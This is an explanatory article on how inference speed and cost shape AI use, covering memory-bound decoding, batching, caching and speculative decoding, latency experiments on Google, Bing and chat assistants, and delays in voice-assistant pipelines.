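# How the speed and cost of running AI models shape what they are used for

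## How long an AI model takes to answer, and what the answer costs

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer. Once a model has been trained and released, inference happens every time someone uses it, and every use takes time and costs money. For language models, both are measured per token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The model reads a request and writes its answer in tokens, and providers charge for both, usually less for a token read than for a token written. The cost of one use is the number of tokens read times the price per token read, plus the number written times the price per token written.

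Latency is the time between a request and the reply, measured to either the start or the end of the reply. Someone watching the text appear notices the wait for the first words and then the pace of the rest. For a program that can't continue until the answer is complete, only the total time matters.

A use of AI is practical when the answer is good enough for the purpose, arrives before its deadline and costs less than it is worth. The deadline is the moment after which the answer is useless or the user has gone. It is about a second away in a spoken conversation and the next morning for an overnight job. Meeting all three conditions at once is harder than meeting each separately, because a bigger model improves the answer but delays it, and serving fewer people on each chip speeds the answer up but makes it more expensive.

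### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model answers in two stages, as *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, which includes the question and any instructions, documents and earlier conversation that come with it. For each token, it computes intermediate results called keys and values and stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second stage, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

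The time to first token depends mostly on prefill, but also on the network and any queue at the provider. Decode sets the output speed, meaning the tokens per second that one user receives after the answer begins. The time to first token and the output speed can change independently. For example, Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the output speed at a higher price, but is not designed to shorten the time to first token.

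The two stages also strain different parts of a chip. The whole prompt is available when prefill starts, so the chip can process all its tokens together and use each number it fetches from memory for many of them. In decode for a single user, the chip fetches the entire model to produce each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts decode at one or two arithmetic operations per byte fetched, which leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that decode moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill.

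Prefill, when the model reads the prompt, is usually limited by the chip's arithmetic capacity, while decoding, when it writes the answer, is usually limited by memory. In the simulations in *SPAD* (2025), prefill shifts towards the memory limit when prompts are very long or only around 64 tokens, and decoding shifts towards the arithmetic limit when it serves a great many users at once. The usual pattern still explains much of the difference in price between input and output tokens. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) estimates that chips use about 17% of their arithmetic capacity in decoding and probably 50% or more in prefill, which would make a token about three times cheaper to read than to write.

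### The limit that memory sets

A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, occupies 70 GB if each parameter takes up one byte. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that researchers still use for many of their published measurements, reads at most 3.35 TB per second from its memory. It therefore needs about 21 milliseconds to read the whole model, which it must do for every token. This limits one user to about 48 tokens per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. At that speed the chip produces about 172,000 tokens an hour, so at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost about $17.

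Erdil's simplest formula covers this case and shows the way out of it:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests the chip serves at once, and C the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is the time to read the parameters. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, which takes about two operations per parameter for each request. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the total time is the larger of the two.

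The number of requests appears only in the second term. If 32 users share each reading of the model, each still gets 48 tokens per second, the chip produces 32 times as many tokens, and the cost falls to about $0.54 per million tokens. At the H100's nominal speed for one-byte numbers, the arithmetic for those 32 users takes a little over 2 milliseconds, while reading the model takes 21. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading only at about 300 requests. Beyond that point, each additional request slows every user down without reducing the cost per token.

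*SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the matrix multiplications of a 27-billion-parameter model on an H100 took 17.88 milliseconds for one token. Processing 64 tokens together took 18.58 milliseconds, only about 4% longer.

Real systems fall well short of the ideal figures, partly for practical reasons. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about 75% of their rated bandwidth, which lowers the 48 tokens per second to 36. An hour with few requests costs the same $3 as a busy one. The H100 also holds only 80 GB, so a 70 GB model leaves 10 GB for the key-value caches of all 32 users.

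Those caches add a separate cost because users with different conversations cannot share them. In Erdil's example, a 100,000-token conversation with Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, has a 36 GB cache, and the chips read all of it for each new token. At $2 per chip-hour, this reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens, and serving more users at once does not reduce that cost.

Spreading the model over more chips increases its speed, but less than proportionally. Each chip reads only its own share of the model, but the chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes some microseconds. Erdil's full calculation gives a top speed of 152 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B at one byte per parameter, using 24 H100s. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, 24 would produce about 1,150 tokens per second.

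Software also slows models down. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving a single user on four kinds of Nvidia chip. With one of these models, the L4 reached about 81% of its rated bandwidth, while the H100, whose rated bandwidth is eleven times higher, reached only 27%. Chen attributes this to launch overhead: the host computer has to start each of many small operations, and that fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time when the operations themselves are quick. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of operations once and replayed it without the separate launches. The H100 sped up by a factor of 1.26 and the L4 by 1.03. The larger gain on the H100 fits Chen's explanation, but it raises that chip only from 27% to about a third of its rated bandwidth, so most of the gap must have other causes. Larger models probably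 lose a smaller share of the bandwidth, since reading their parameters takes longer relative to everything else. In the 27-billion-parameter system that Li and colleagues tuned, reading the parameters took up 80% of each step.

### Ways to make answers faster or cheaper

Batching, or serving many requests together, is the most effective way to lower cost. Under the simple formula, a batch can grow to 300 requests with no penalty. In practice, each request adds its own cache reading and its own traffic between chips, so providers have to choose between speed and cost. If 24 chips at $2 an hour each gave one user Erdil's top speed of 152 tokens per second, the tokens would cost about $88 per million. At 99 tokens per second, about a third slower, seven chips can serve 109 requests together for $0.37 per million. The first arrangement is an extreme that nobody would run for long, since a few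 extra users would hardly slow it. These figures are providers' costs, and OpenAI's price cuts for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 are better evidence of what customers pay.

Prompt caching saves on prefill but does not change output speed. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses the stored keys and values and charges less for those tokens. This suits agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, because every step sends the same long instructions again. Lumer and colleagues ran research agents with a 10,000-token set of instructions on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the best caching strategy for each model, costs fell by 41% to 80% and the time to first token fell by 6% to 31%. On GPT-4o, however, caching everything lengthened the time to first token by 9%, perhaps because the provider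 spent time storing search results that no later session would use. Because the match has to be exact, a changing timestamp at the top of the instructions removes the whole benefit.

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token per pass. A small, fast draft model writes several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so the chip reads the large model's parameters only once for the whole check. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token with its own, and the process repeats. The acceptance rule compares the probabilities that the two models give each token, and in theory it guarantees that the final text has the same distribution as text from the large model alone. If the large model accepts each token with a probability of 80% and the draft is four tokens long, a pass yields an average of (1 − 0.8⁴)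 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or just under three tokens.

Speculative decoding uses spare computing capacity to reduce reads from memory, so it works best when the chip has capacity to spare. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested it in vLLM, a widely used serving program, in *Speculative Decoding* (2026). On school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, the speedup fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. Li and colleagues, using a different model and draft method, found that the standard software ran at 0.68 times the speed of ordinary decoding with 16 to 48 requests. Their own system, in which AI coding agents search for the best settings for each chip and model, turned that loss into a gain of 2.09 times. Its best average speedups were 10.87 times for a single request, 5.67 times for six to ten requests at once and 3.93 times for 16 to 24. *Speculative Speculative Decoding*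 (2026), which reports a speedup of almost 5 times on average, also has its biggest gains at small batches. Most headline speedups in this field apply to a single user who has the hardware to themselves.

A smaller model is faster and cheaper because it has fewer parameters to read from memory. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of size, so a model with a quarter of the parameters runs about twice as fast. Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, get part of this benefit without reducing their total number of parameters. They divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few for each token. For one user, this reduces both reading and arithmetic. With many users, the saving in arithmetic remains, but much of the saving in reading disappears because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 16,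 a batch of 32 tokens will use about 87% of the experts on average.

Lower numerical precision means storing each parameter in fewer bits. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, going from 16 bits to 4 raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens, mostly because four chips can then do the work of 13. Whether these gains appear in practice depends on the software. On the L4, Chen measured 62.3 milliseconds per token at 16 bits, and 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 milliseconds with three different 4-bit programs. Rounding can also make the answers worse, but Li and colleagues' 12-bit format loses no information and still speeds up ordinary decoding for one request by 19% to 28%.

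Some specialised chips have enough memory on the chip to hold a large share of a model's parameters. Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 GB of on-chip memory, and spreads a model over several of them so that the parameters never have to be loaded from outside. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol on this hardware for a small group of customers, at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Speed does not rise in proportion to memory bandwidth, because the delays between chips remain. Erdil notes that Groq's specialised chips have a bandwidth of up to 80 TB per second, compared with 3.3 for Nvidia's H100, but that the fastest services on Nvidia chips were only two to three times slower.

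Combining several of these methods can produce speeds that none could reach alone. In June 2026 Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reached more than 1,000 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model on one machine with eight ordinary graphics chips. A dense model of that size, stored at 4 bits per parameter and run on eight H100s, could not exceed about 54 tokens per second. Xiaomi's model is sparse, so it avoids reading most of its parameters for each token. The engineers stored the experts at 4 bits and left the rest at its original precision, because cutting everything to 4 bits had harmed reasoning and code. They also used a draft model that fills in a whole block of tokens at once. Xiaomi charged three times its normal price for about ten times the speed, but only in a two-week promotion for approved applicants, so that price is weak evidence of what it would cost to offer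 such speed to everyone.

### Delays over many steps

The difference between 50 and 750 tokens per second may hardly matter for a single short answer, but it matters for agents, because each step waits for the one before. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and writes 500 tokens in each, with a one-second wait before each step's first token. At 50 tokens per second, it spends 200 seconds writing and 20 seconds waiting, for a total of 220 seconds. At 750 tokens per second, it spends about 13 seconds writing and still spends 20 seconds waiting, for a total of about 33 seconds.

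Output is 15 times faster, but the whole task is only 6.6 times faster. The waits, which were a small share of the total time before, now make up 60% of it, so shortening them matters more. Cutting each wait by 30%, about the best that Lumer and colleagues got from caching, saves six seconds in both cases, which is 3% of the slow agent's time and 18% of the fast one's. Web searches and software tests add further time, which a faster model does not shorten.

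Cerebras's own test of the OpenAI service gave a similar result. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports that whole tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, finished 5.6 times faster, well below the advertised 14 times for output. If the output really ran 14 times faster throughout, about an eighth of the original time must have been spent on something other than writing tokens. The 5.6 figure is a vendor's measurement of its own product, but it is less flattering than the advertised figure and more useful to a buyer.

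Longer reasoning can cancel out the gains entirely. Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before the answer, and the customer pays for it at the output price. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared models across seven benchmarks and found that reasoning tokens made up a median 94.7% of the cost of inference. The extra tokens were worth paying for in competition mathematics and programming, where each step builds on the last, but did little for questions that mainly test recall. More effort also brought diminishing returns. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, moving GPT-5.5 from high effort to the next level raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and in some other cases accuracy fell.

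The trend is still towards more reasoning. *OckBench* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the outputs of reasoning models grow about fivefold a year. At that rate, longer outputs would cancel out a 15-fold gain in speed in about 20 months. If the 20-step agent writes 7,500 tokens per step instead of 500, it again takes 220 seconds at 750 tokens per second, and its owner pays for 150,000 output tokens instead of 10,000.

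## Search engines and chat assistants: experiments that delayed the reply

Experimenters can measure how much speed matters by deliberately slowing a service for randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. Google and Microsoft did this with their search engines, and academic researchers have done it with chatbots. On the search engines, delays of a few tenths of a second reduced revenue and the number of searches people made. In the chatbot experiments, much longer waits often did little harm, and people sometimes rated the slower answers higher.

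### The 0.1, 1 and 10 second rules

Before companies could test delays on millions of people, designers worked from rules of thumb. A reply within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, and one within about 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought. After about 10 seconds, attention wanders. Coding Horror's *Speed Still Matters* quotes these limits from the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen. They go back to Robert Miller, an IBM psychologist who analysed dialogue between people and computers in 1968. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Miller also suggested a pause of about four seconds can break the thread of a conversation. The paper treats the 1 and 10 second figures as rough regions rather than sharp limits.

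People have become less willing to wait for computers. Lohr (2012), in *For Impatient Web Users, an Eye Blink Is Just Too Long*, recalls an early remark that waits of more than 10 seconds destroy the illusion of having a computer to oneself. People later expected a web page to load within four seconds, and then within two. How long they will wait also depends on what they are doing. Someone dragging an object across a screen needs a response within about 200 milliseconds to feel in control of it. In a controlled study that Tan and colleagues cite, adding half a second to each action in an interactive chart led people to explore less of the data and learn less from it.

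Taken literally, the rules imply that adding a few tenths of a second hardly matters unless it pushes the total wait past one of the limits. The search experiments are a good test of this because most of the delays they added were that short.

### Delays on live search engines

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which Google's servers paused for one group of users but not for a control group. Google can send the top of a results page before the results are ready, so the engineers could put the pause in different places. They measured how many searches each user made per day, assuming that satisfied users search more.

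| Where the pause came | Added delay | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any part of the page | 50 ms | 4 weeks | none reported |
| Before any part of the page | 100 ms | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| After the page header | 200 ms | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| After the page header | 400 ms | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| After the sponsored links | 200 ms | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

The largest effect was a loss of about one search in 170. Doubling the delay after the header from 200 to 400 milliseconds doubled the loss, so there is no sign of a threshold between the two. A 100-millisecond delay before any part of the page appeared reduced searches by two thirds as much as a 200-millisecond delay after the header. Perhaps a blank screen is worse than a partly filled one, but Brutlag gives no sample sizes, and the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. The paper also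 gives no revenue figures.

The effect of the delays grew over time. Among users who had been in the experiment from the start, the 400 millisecond delay reduced daily searches by 0.44% in the first three weeks and 0.74% in the next three. The figures for the 200 millisecond delay were 0.22% and 0.36%. After Google removed the longer delay, the same people still searched an average of 0.21% less than the control group over the next five weeks. This lasting drop is the best published evidence that a slow service can change habits, although Google's counts can't show whether people had moved to another search engine or just looked fewer things up.

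Probably few of these users knew that their results had been delayed. Tan and colleagues note that people notice delays in web search when they exceed roughly one second. Google's delays were all well below that. *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*, by Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone, compared two mock search engines, one with a delay of 250 milliseconds and the other with a delay of two to five seconds. When the slow one took five seconds, users said that the fast one seemed faster. A survey would probably have missed the effect of a 200-millisecond delay.

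Microsoft tried longer delays on Bing. Eric Schurman of Bing presented the results alongside Brutlag at the Velocity conference in June 2009, though Microsoft and Google had run their experiments independently. Both companies could test changes to their sites on a small share of real users, according to Web Performance's *velocity conference business impact of performance* (2009). *Do Small Changes in Performance Really Matter* (2009) reports that a two-second delay reduced searches per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%. Souders (2010), in *WPO*, gives the same revenue figure, and WPO Stats adds that a one-second delay reduced revenue by 2.8%. These are second-hand reports of a talk, so they deserve less weight than Brutlag's paper. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from Google's part of the session.

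DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance* reports that when Bing's engineers delayed the page by one second, users took almost two seconds longer to respond. They had probably stopped paying attention and needed time to refocus. Bing also tried sending the top of the page early, while the server was still working on the results. User satisfaction rose by 0.7%, which according to Web Performance was more than many new features had achieved.

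The most informative of the Bing tests came later. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that Bing slowed its servers for two weeks, by 100 milliseconds for 10% of users and by 250 milliseconds for another 10%. The longer delay cut revenue by about 1.5% and the rate of clicks by 0.25%. From this they conclude that every 100 milliseconds saved would raise revenue by 0.6%. Because the experiment only made Bing slower, this conclusion assumes that the relationship between delay and revenue is close to a straight line around the current speed, so that a small speedup would raise revenue by as much as an equal slowdown lowers it. Tests with delays of different lengths supported this for Bing, but only at speeds slower than the current one.

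On that estimate, an engineer who made the servers 10 milliseconds faster would more than cover the full annual cost of their own employment. By 2017, each tenth of a second saved was worth $18 million to Bing, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020). The 2014 paper reports no measurements from after the two weeks, so the test can't confirm Google's finding about habits.

The revenue effect per millisecond is also about three times larger than in the 2009 experiment, where a two-second delay reduced revenue by 4.3%, or roughly 0.2% per 100 milliseconds. Each extra millisecond may matter less as delays get longer, or Bing's users and advertisements may have changed between the experiments. Kohavi and colleagues warn that a slowdown test measures the value of speed only for the site and audience at the time of the test. Percentages from one product are a poor guide to another, especially to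 an AI assistant.

The effect of a delay also depends on which part of the page is late. In another Bing test, Microsoft delayed only the right-hand column, by 250 milliseconds, and detected no effect on its main measures, even with almost 20 million users in the experiment. Delaying the whole page by the same amount had reduced revenue by 1.5%. People respond to the wait for the part they came for, which is one reason chat assistants show their answers as they write them.

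Marissa Mayer, then at Google, gave a much larger figure that has circulated for years. She said that traffic and revenue fell by 20% in an experiment that showed users 30 results instead of 10. Coding Horror recounts that she blamed the slower page, which took 0.9 seconds to generate instead of 0.4. But the experiment changed the number of results as well as the speed, and by the Bing estimate, a half-second delay would reduce revenue by only about 3%. When Bing showed 20 results instead of 10, adding one more advertisement made up for the lost revenue, even though it slowed the page slightly more. Kohavi and colleagues therefore suspect that the balance between advertisements and ordinary results explains more of Google's 20% drop than speed does. The 20% figure probably overstates the effect of a half-second delay several times over.

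### Waiting 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chat assistant

Users of chat assistants often wait seconds for the first word to appear, and longer when the model reasons first. Tan and colleagues tested how such waits affect people. They recruited adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least once a month through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed the results for 240 of them. Each person worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was then the default in the free version of ChatGPT, through a chat page the researchers had built.

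The software held back every answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the request, then released it at 25 tokens per second. Each participant had the same wait for every request and saw only a pulsing cursor during it. Half of the participants did creation tasks: writing a slogan, suggesting activities for distracted pupils and filling in the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks, such as finding the gaps in a memo that compared a promotion with a new job.

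The length of the wait made no detectable difference to how often participants prompted the model, copied, pasted or started a new chat. It also made no detectable difference to the effort or frustration they reported. The kind of task did affect the number of prompts, which averaged 6.20 for creation and 5.14 for advice.

The wait did change how participants rated the answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, and the rating at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. The wait had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding of the task or trust.

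The usefulness result is the weaker of the two. The researchers asked for seven ratings of quality, so one may reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. A strict correction for seven tests would require a p-value of about 0.007. The effect on thoughtfulness just meets that threshold, but the effect on usefulness (p = 0.028) does not.

The researchers dropped 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than assigned. This rule allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the two-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group. If it removed people with slow connections mainly from the two-second group, the groups may no longer have been quite comparable.

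Participants' comments suggest why a slower answer might look better. About 27% of the two-second group said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% of the nine-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed one, 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the model was thinking or processing. About 14% wondered whether something had gone wrong, most often after the longest waits. Only 7% described the delay as frustrating or disruptive.

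### Why the search and chat results differ

A person who finds a search engine slow can easily give up or try another one. The people in the chat experiment received $4 for completing the study, and they had no other assistant on the page to switch to. The buttons for sending, editing and starting again did not work until the answer was complete. If waiting mainly makes people leave, an experiment that makes leaving difficult will show little effect.

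The delays were also a small part of the session. People sent five or six prompts each, so the nine-second group waited about 40 seconds longer in total than the two-second group, in a session that typically took 25 minutes. Even the 20-second group waited less than two minutes longer. The text then appeared at a fixed pace, and a 300-token answer took another 12 seconds to finish. The complete answer therefore arrived after 14, 21 or 32 seconds, a smaller relative difference than in the waits for the first word.

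The experiments also differed in how small an effect they could detect. With about 80 people per wait, and prompt counts that varied as much as these did, the chat experiment could reliably detect a change of about one prompt per person or more, which is roughly a fifth. Google's largest effect was 0.6%. In the chat experiment, that would be 0.03 prompts per person, and detecting it would take something like 100,000 people in each group. So the chat result rules out a large change in prompting under these conditions, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect the size of Google's.

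The two kinds of experiment also hardly overlap in the delays they tested. The longest Bing delay, two seconds, was the shortest wait in the chat experiment. The chat researchers chose two seconds as a practical lower limit because the language models of the time rarely answered within a second. Their experiment therefore didn't measure the gain from cutting a two-second wait to a few tenths of a second.

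A wait can also mean different things to users of search engines and chat assistants. A search engine looks up pages that already exist, and its users have learned to expect them at once. A chat assistant takes turns with its user and composes something new, so the user may see a pause as a sign of effort. Tan and colleagues cite a study of image generators in which people sometimes rated identical pictures more highly after a longer wait. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the search engine experiments, since someone may think better of a slow answer and still ask fewer questions over the following month.

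### Age, experience and signs of activity

In an earlier laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe, 202 students asked a chatbot to help them find a better mobile phone plan. The chatbot answered either within 0.2 to 0.4 seconds or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The slower replies raised the sense of human contact by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale among students who had never used a chatbot, but lowered it by 0.51 points among those who had. Students who felt more of that contact were also more willing to use the chatbot again.

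Newcomers and experienced students rated the slow version about equally, but the instant version seemed unnatural to newcomers and normal to experienced students. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if practice changes the reaction, any benefit from a delay will shrink as more people get used to chatbots.

Age also seems to matter. Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, had 160 people in Taiwan talk to a companion chatbot that replied after either about 3 seconds or 10 to 60 seconds. The younger group, aged 18 to 23, preferred the quick replies, and the older group, aged 56 to 81, preferred the slow ones. Younger people usually have more experience with chatbots, so the difference may partly reflect experience, as in the Karlsruhe result. The companion setting probably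 matters too, since people talking for company are under less time pressure than people asking about a phone bill.

Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, showed 214 students a video of a customer booking a hotel room through a chatbot, which replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20. Longer waits did lower satisfaction with this ordinary service request, but less so when the chatbot displayed the animated dots of a typing indicator. In a second experiment, about a service that had gone wrong, a moderate delay combined with words of emotional support improved opinions of the chatbot. The students in the first experiment were watching someone else's booking, so they had nothing of their own to lose by waiting, although the slowest video took three minutes instead of one.

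All of this concerns text. In spoken conversation, a pause of even two seconds is hard to pass off as normal.

None of these chatbot experiments measured how many people abandoned a request or came back the next week. Participants reported their satisfaction or their intention to use the chatbot again, and such an intention is easy to state at the end of a paid session. A company with a chat assistant could measure actual behavior by repeating Brutlag's design, delaying replies to some users by half a second for six weeks and then tracking those users for another five. Without such an experiment, there is still a statistical link between latency and the number of tokens people buy, discussed with the GPT-5.6 price cuts of July 2026.

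### Slowing answers down on purpose

If people rate an answer that takes nine seconds more highly than one that takes two, a company might be tempted to delay its answers. Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it replied unnaturally fast. Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing assistants and research tools might sometimes pace their tools' responses, even when the model could reply sooner.

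A better argument for delay than higher product ratings is that it may improve the user's judgement. Designers use the term "positive friction" for small obstacles that interrupt an automatic reaction and give a person time to think. Earlier studies that Tan and colleagues cite found that well-designed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and rely less on AI. This could be useful where accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences. But Tan and colleagues' own experiment offers little evidence of such benefits. Only five participants described using the wait productively, for example by planning the next question, and the researchers measured behaviour, ratings and workload but not whether anyone's work got better.

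The main objection is that a deliberate delay misleads people. The same model wrote the answers in all three groups, so the longer wait, and not the quality of the answers, explains the higher ratings for thoughtfulness. A delay would presumably raise the ratings of wrong answers just as much. Tan and colleagues raise the problem themselves, and cite a classification of deceptive designs that calls it "performative deliberation". They worry most about people who know little about the subject, because they are the most likely to trust a slow answer too much and the least able to check it.

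An artificial delay is harder to defend when an honest alternative would work as well, even if interfaces contain plenty of harmless pretence and the pause helps people by making them more careful. An assistant could ask users what they expect the answer to contain before showing it, or let them choose a slower mode and explain what it is for. In another of the studies that Tan and colleagues cite, a message such as "Analyzing your request" increased trust. That message is true while the model is working but false if the finished answer is being held back.

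Adding seven seconds to each step of a 20-step agent would also lengthen the task by 140 seconds, with no user watching who might see the delay as a sign of effort. In medicine, finance or an emergency, even one artificial pause could do harm.

Holding back a finished answer also saves the provider almost nothing, because the computation is already done. The provider could make the seven-second wait benefit users by using the time for more reasoning, where that improves the answer, or for serving more people per chip at a lower price.

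## Voice assistants: answering within the pause of a conversation

In Tan and colleagues' text experiment, a nine-second wait made a chat assistant's answers seem more thoughtful. On the phone, nine seconds of silence would probably make a caller ask whether anyone was still there. People in conversation reply to each other much faster than that, and few AI systems can match their speed.

### Why people answer within 200 milliseconds

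*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) used video recordings of everyday conversation to time replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages, from major world languages to those of small traditional communities. The mean gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, averaging 469. These times count a nod or an audible breath as the start of a reply, so the first word often came a little later. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

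Nobody can hear the end of a question, think of a reply and start speaking within the usual pause between turns. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports that some consonants contain up to 180 milliseconds of silence, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to be sure that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between just two prepared responses takes another 350 milliseconds. Someone who waited for silence would therefore start about 550 milliseconds after the end of the question, but in the conversations the paper reviews, 70% to 82% of turns begin within 500 milliseconds. Preparing a new word takes at least 600 milliseconds, and *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* reports that preparing a whole sentence takes well over a second.

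People must therefore start planning a reply while the other person is still talking. In one experiment that Levinson and Torreira describe, listeners had to press a button when a speaker finished. When the ending was predictable, their brain activity showed signs of preparation about 1,200 milliseconds before it, roughly halfway through the turn. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* cautions that the laboratory times come mostly from people naming pictures, which is unlike conversation, and that many quick turns are only a murmur of agreement or begin with a filler. These points make quick replies less impressive, but giving a full reply within half a second still requires planning it before the other person finishes.

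Listeners also begin to suspect a refusal or some other problem when a reply takes longer than 600 or 700 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira quote a phone call in which a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question: "Probably not." Callers may make allowances for a machine, so a voice assistant can be useful without replying as quickly as a person would. Developers commonly aim for a gap of about a second.

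### The delay of a chained system

Many voice assistants run three models in sequence. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), on voice agents in health care, allows 150 to 300 milliseconds for detecting that the caller has finished and transcribing the words, about 500 for the language model's first token, and 100 to 200 for the first audio. The total of 750 to 1,000 milliseconds includes no time for network delay.

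Callers can wait much longer than that in practice. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that negotiate freight prices. A program played recorded lines as the trucking company and measured the time from the end of each line until it detected an answer. One of the agents used LiveKit, an open-source framework for building such chains, with OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini as the language model. The table gives this agent's median times, except for speech synthesis, which *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured at about 220 milliseconds with the same supplier.

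| Stage | Duration | Added to the caller's wait |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the caller's speech reaches the system | 423 ms | 423 ms |
| The system decides that the caller has finished | 578 ms | 578 ms |
| Transcription | 237 ms | none, because it runs during the decision |
| First piece of the language model's reply | 680 ms | 491 ms, because it starts during the decision |
| First audio from speech synthesis | 220 ms | 220 ms |
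| The audio travels back to the caller | 214 ms | 214 ms |
| Total | | about 1,930 ms |

The measured median was 2,110 milliseconds for replies that required no lookup. Medians of separate stages rarely add up exactly to the overall median, and in 31% of all replies LiveKit wrongly predicted that the caller had more to say and waited about 2.5 seconds before continuing.

The language model accounts for only a quarter of the caller's wait. If it produced its first words instantly, the caller would still wait about 1.4 seconds. A faster model helps more when the agent has to use a tool, such as to check a price, because the model runs twice, first to request the check and then to write an answer from the result. About 65% of LiveKit's replies included a tool call, and these took 1.1 seconds longer than the others. A real call would also have the delay of the telephone network, which the test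 left out.

It is hard to tell when a caller has finished because silence is a poor clue. Levinson and Torreira report that pauses within one person's speech are on average about 140 milliseconds longer than the gaps between speakers. A system that responds after a short silence will therefore cut people off, but waiting longer makes it slow. Popoca Moran and colleagues also tested Pipecat, a similar framework that by default waits for only 0.2 seconds of silence, compared with LiveKit's 0.55. In 77 calls each, Pipecat split the caller's lines 513 times and LiveKit 43 times. Pipecat's splits did little harm because it joined the pieces before answering.

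A voice framework's own latency figures can understate the delay a listener experiences. Pipecat and LiveKit reported almost equal medians across all replies, 2,371 and 2,417 milliseconds, but the listener waited 2,616 and 3,090 milliseconds. The frameworks measure from when they detect the end of speech to when they release the audio, so they leave out the time the sound spends travelling.

### Models that listen while they speak

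OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the company shortened the chain in two steps. The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature used three models. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that takes in and produces audio. This removed the handovers between models, but the system still waited for a silence before it replied. GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, it chooses whether to talk, keep listening or request help. It hands difficult questions to a slower text model and can keep the conversation going in the meantime.

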